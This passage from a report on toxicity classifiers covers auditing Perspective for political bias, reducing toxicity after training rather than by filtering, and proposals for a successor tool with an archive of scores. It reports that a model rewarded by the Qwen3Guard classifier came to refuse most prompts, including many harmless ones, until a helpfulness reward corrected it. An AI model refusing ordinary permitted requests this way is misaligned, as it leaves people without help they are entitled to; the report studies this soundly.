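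Democrats, Republicans and Independents should all rate the statements, and the dataset should keep each person's rating instead of merging them into one label. In other countries, the raters would have to come from the local parties. If two people from each group rated every statement, 1,100 civil statements on each side would require 13,200 ratings. Getting a separate answer for each of ten issues could take ten times as many.

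Part of the test set should stay private, because a developer who trains on the test sentences could get equal scores for them without treating other political text more evenly. OpenAI trained its classifier on templates much like the ones Rozado later used to test it. The results should include missed abuse as well as false positives, since a developer could also close a gap by letting one side's insults through.

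### Filtering less and correcting behaviour later

A developer can avoid a training filter's mistakes by removing less text and making the model less toxic after training. The best evidence for this is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which trained one-billion-parameter models on the same clean text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. It then tried several corrections, including an instruction to be respectful, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which adjusts the model's internal numbers as it writes.

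Perspective scored the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen from 0 to 100, where a higher score is more toxic:

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but every correction the researchers tried left it the less toxic of the two. They suggest that it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. Once 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic again.

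Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But strong steering raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 46%.

These were small models, and Perspective's own errors may have affected the scores. The 4chan text came from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, so it could also have changed the models' politics, but the researchers did not test this. The text was also deliberately extreme, whereas a developer who stopped over-filtering would mostly restore harmless text, such as pages about same-sex marriage. The experiment doesn't show what effect restoring that text would have.

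Later training may also leave some toxicity in place. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that such training made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that some prompts could still lead them to write it.

If a developer uses a classifier to guide later training, that training can reintroduce the classifier's mistakes. The Qwen Team trained a small model with a reward for every response that Qwen3Guard labelled safe, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. About 90% of the test prompts were harmful, but if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless ones too. The reward counted responses labelled "controversial" as unsafe, so it would also discourage answers on contested subjects. When the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard, an outside guard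 model, rated 98% of the resulting answers safe, while one of the team's own larger models rated 87% safe.

Developers can also label or rewrite a toxic text instead of deleting it. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) grade old books and newspapers from 0 to 3 for several kinds of bias and for violence. They keep mildly toxic text with a warning and have the worst text rewritten. Their scale separates a biased belief stated without much aggression (2) from open hatred or a call for violence (3), so a developer could treat an unpopular opinion differently from abuse. But a rewritten text no longer records what its author thought. A language model also did most of the grading, and it was very sensitive to any description of violence, a fault that could affect reporting on crime or war.

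### What should replace Perspective?

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor. Five are technical: fixed versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, the use of context, scores that reflect how much people agree, and separate results for each language. The other five are independence from vendors, openness about models and annotation, a say for affected communities, continuous outside audits, and funding from several sources.

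Fixed classifier versions would make the biggest difference to the remedies above, because nobody can measure a remedy's effect if the classifier changes unannounced. Developers could still update the classifier to catch new slurs, as long as they kept the old version available. The researchers point to EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used tool for testing language models, which gives each test a new version number whenever a change would affect the results.

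Publishing details of how the data was annotated would help explain a gap in flagging once someone has found it. Outsiders could measure how much Perspective over-flagged a dialect, but they couldn't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments was responsible. The proposal asks for annotators' demographics and a record of disagreements by annotator identity and by target group. It doesn't specifically ask for party affiliation, which a political audit would need.

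The ten requirements are an untested proposal. The researchers derived them from the failures of one tool and did not build a successor or estimate its cost. They found no existing classifier that both has fixed versions and states clearly what it measures. Some of the requirements also conflict, because publishing details about annotators makes it harder to protect their privacy.

Their archive of Perspective scores is already available. Between May and August 2026, they sent the service about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets and got scores for 5.9 million. The archive covers the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues, so researchers can still calculate how the final months' scores for "gay" compared with those for other terms. It records the time of each query because Jigsaw doesn't reveal the model's version. It contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the texts may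 since have disappeared from the web.

The archive only has scores for sentences that someone submitted, so anyone who wants to test Perspective on matched political statements has to submit them before the service closes.
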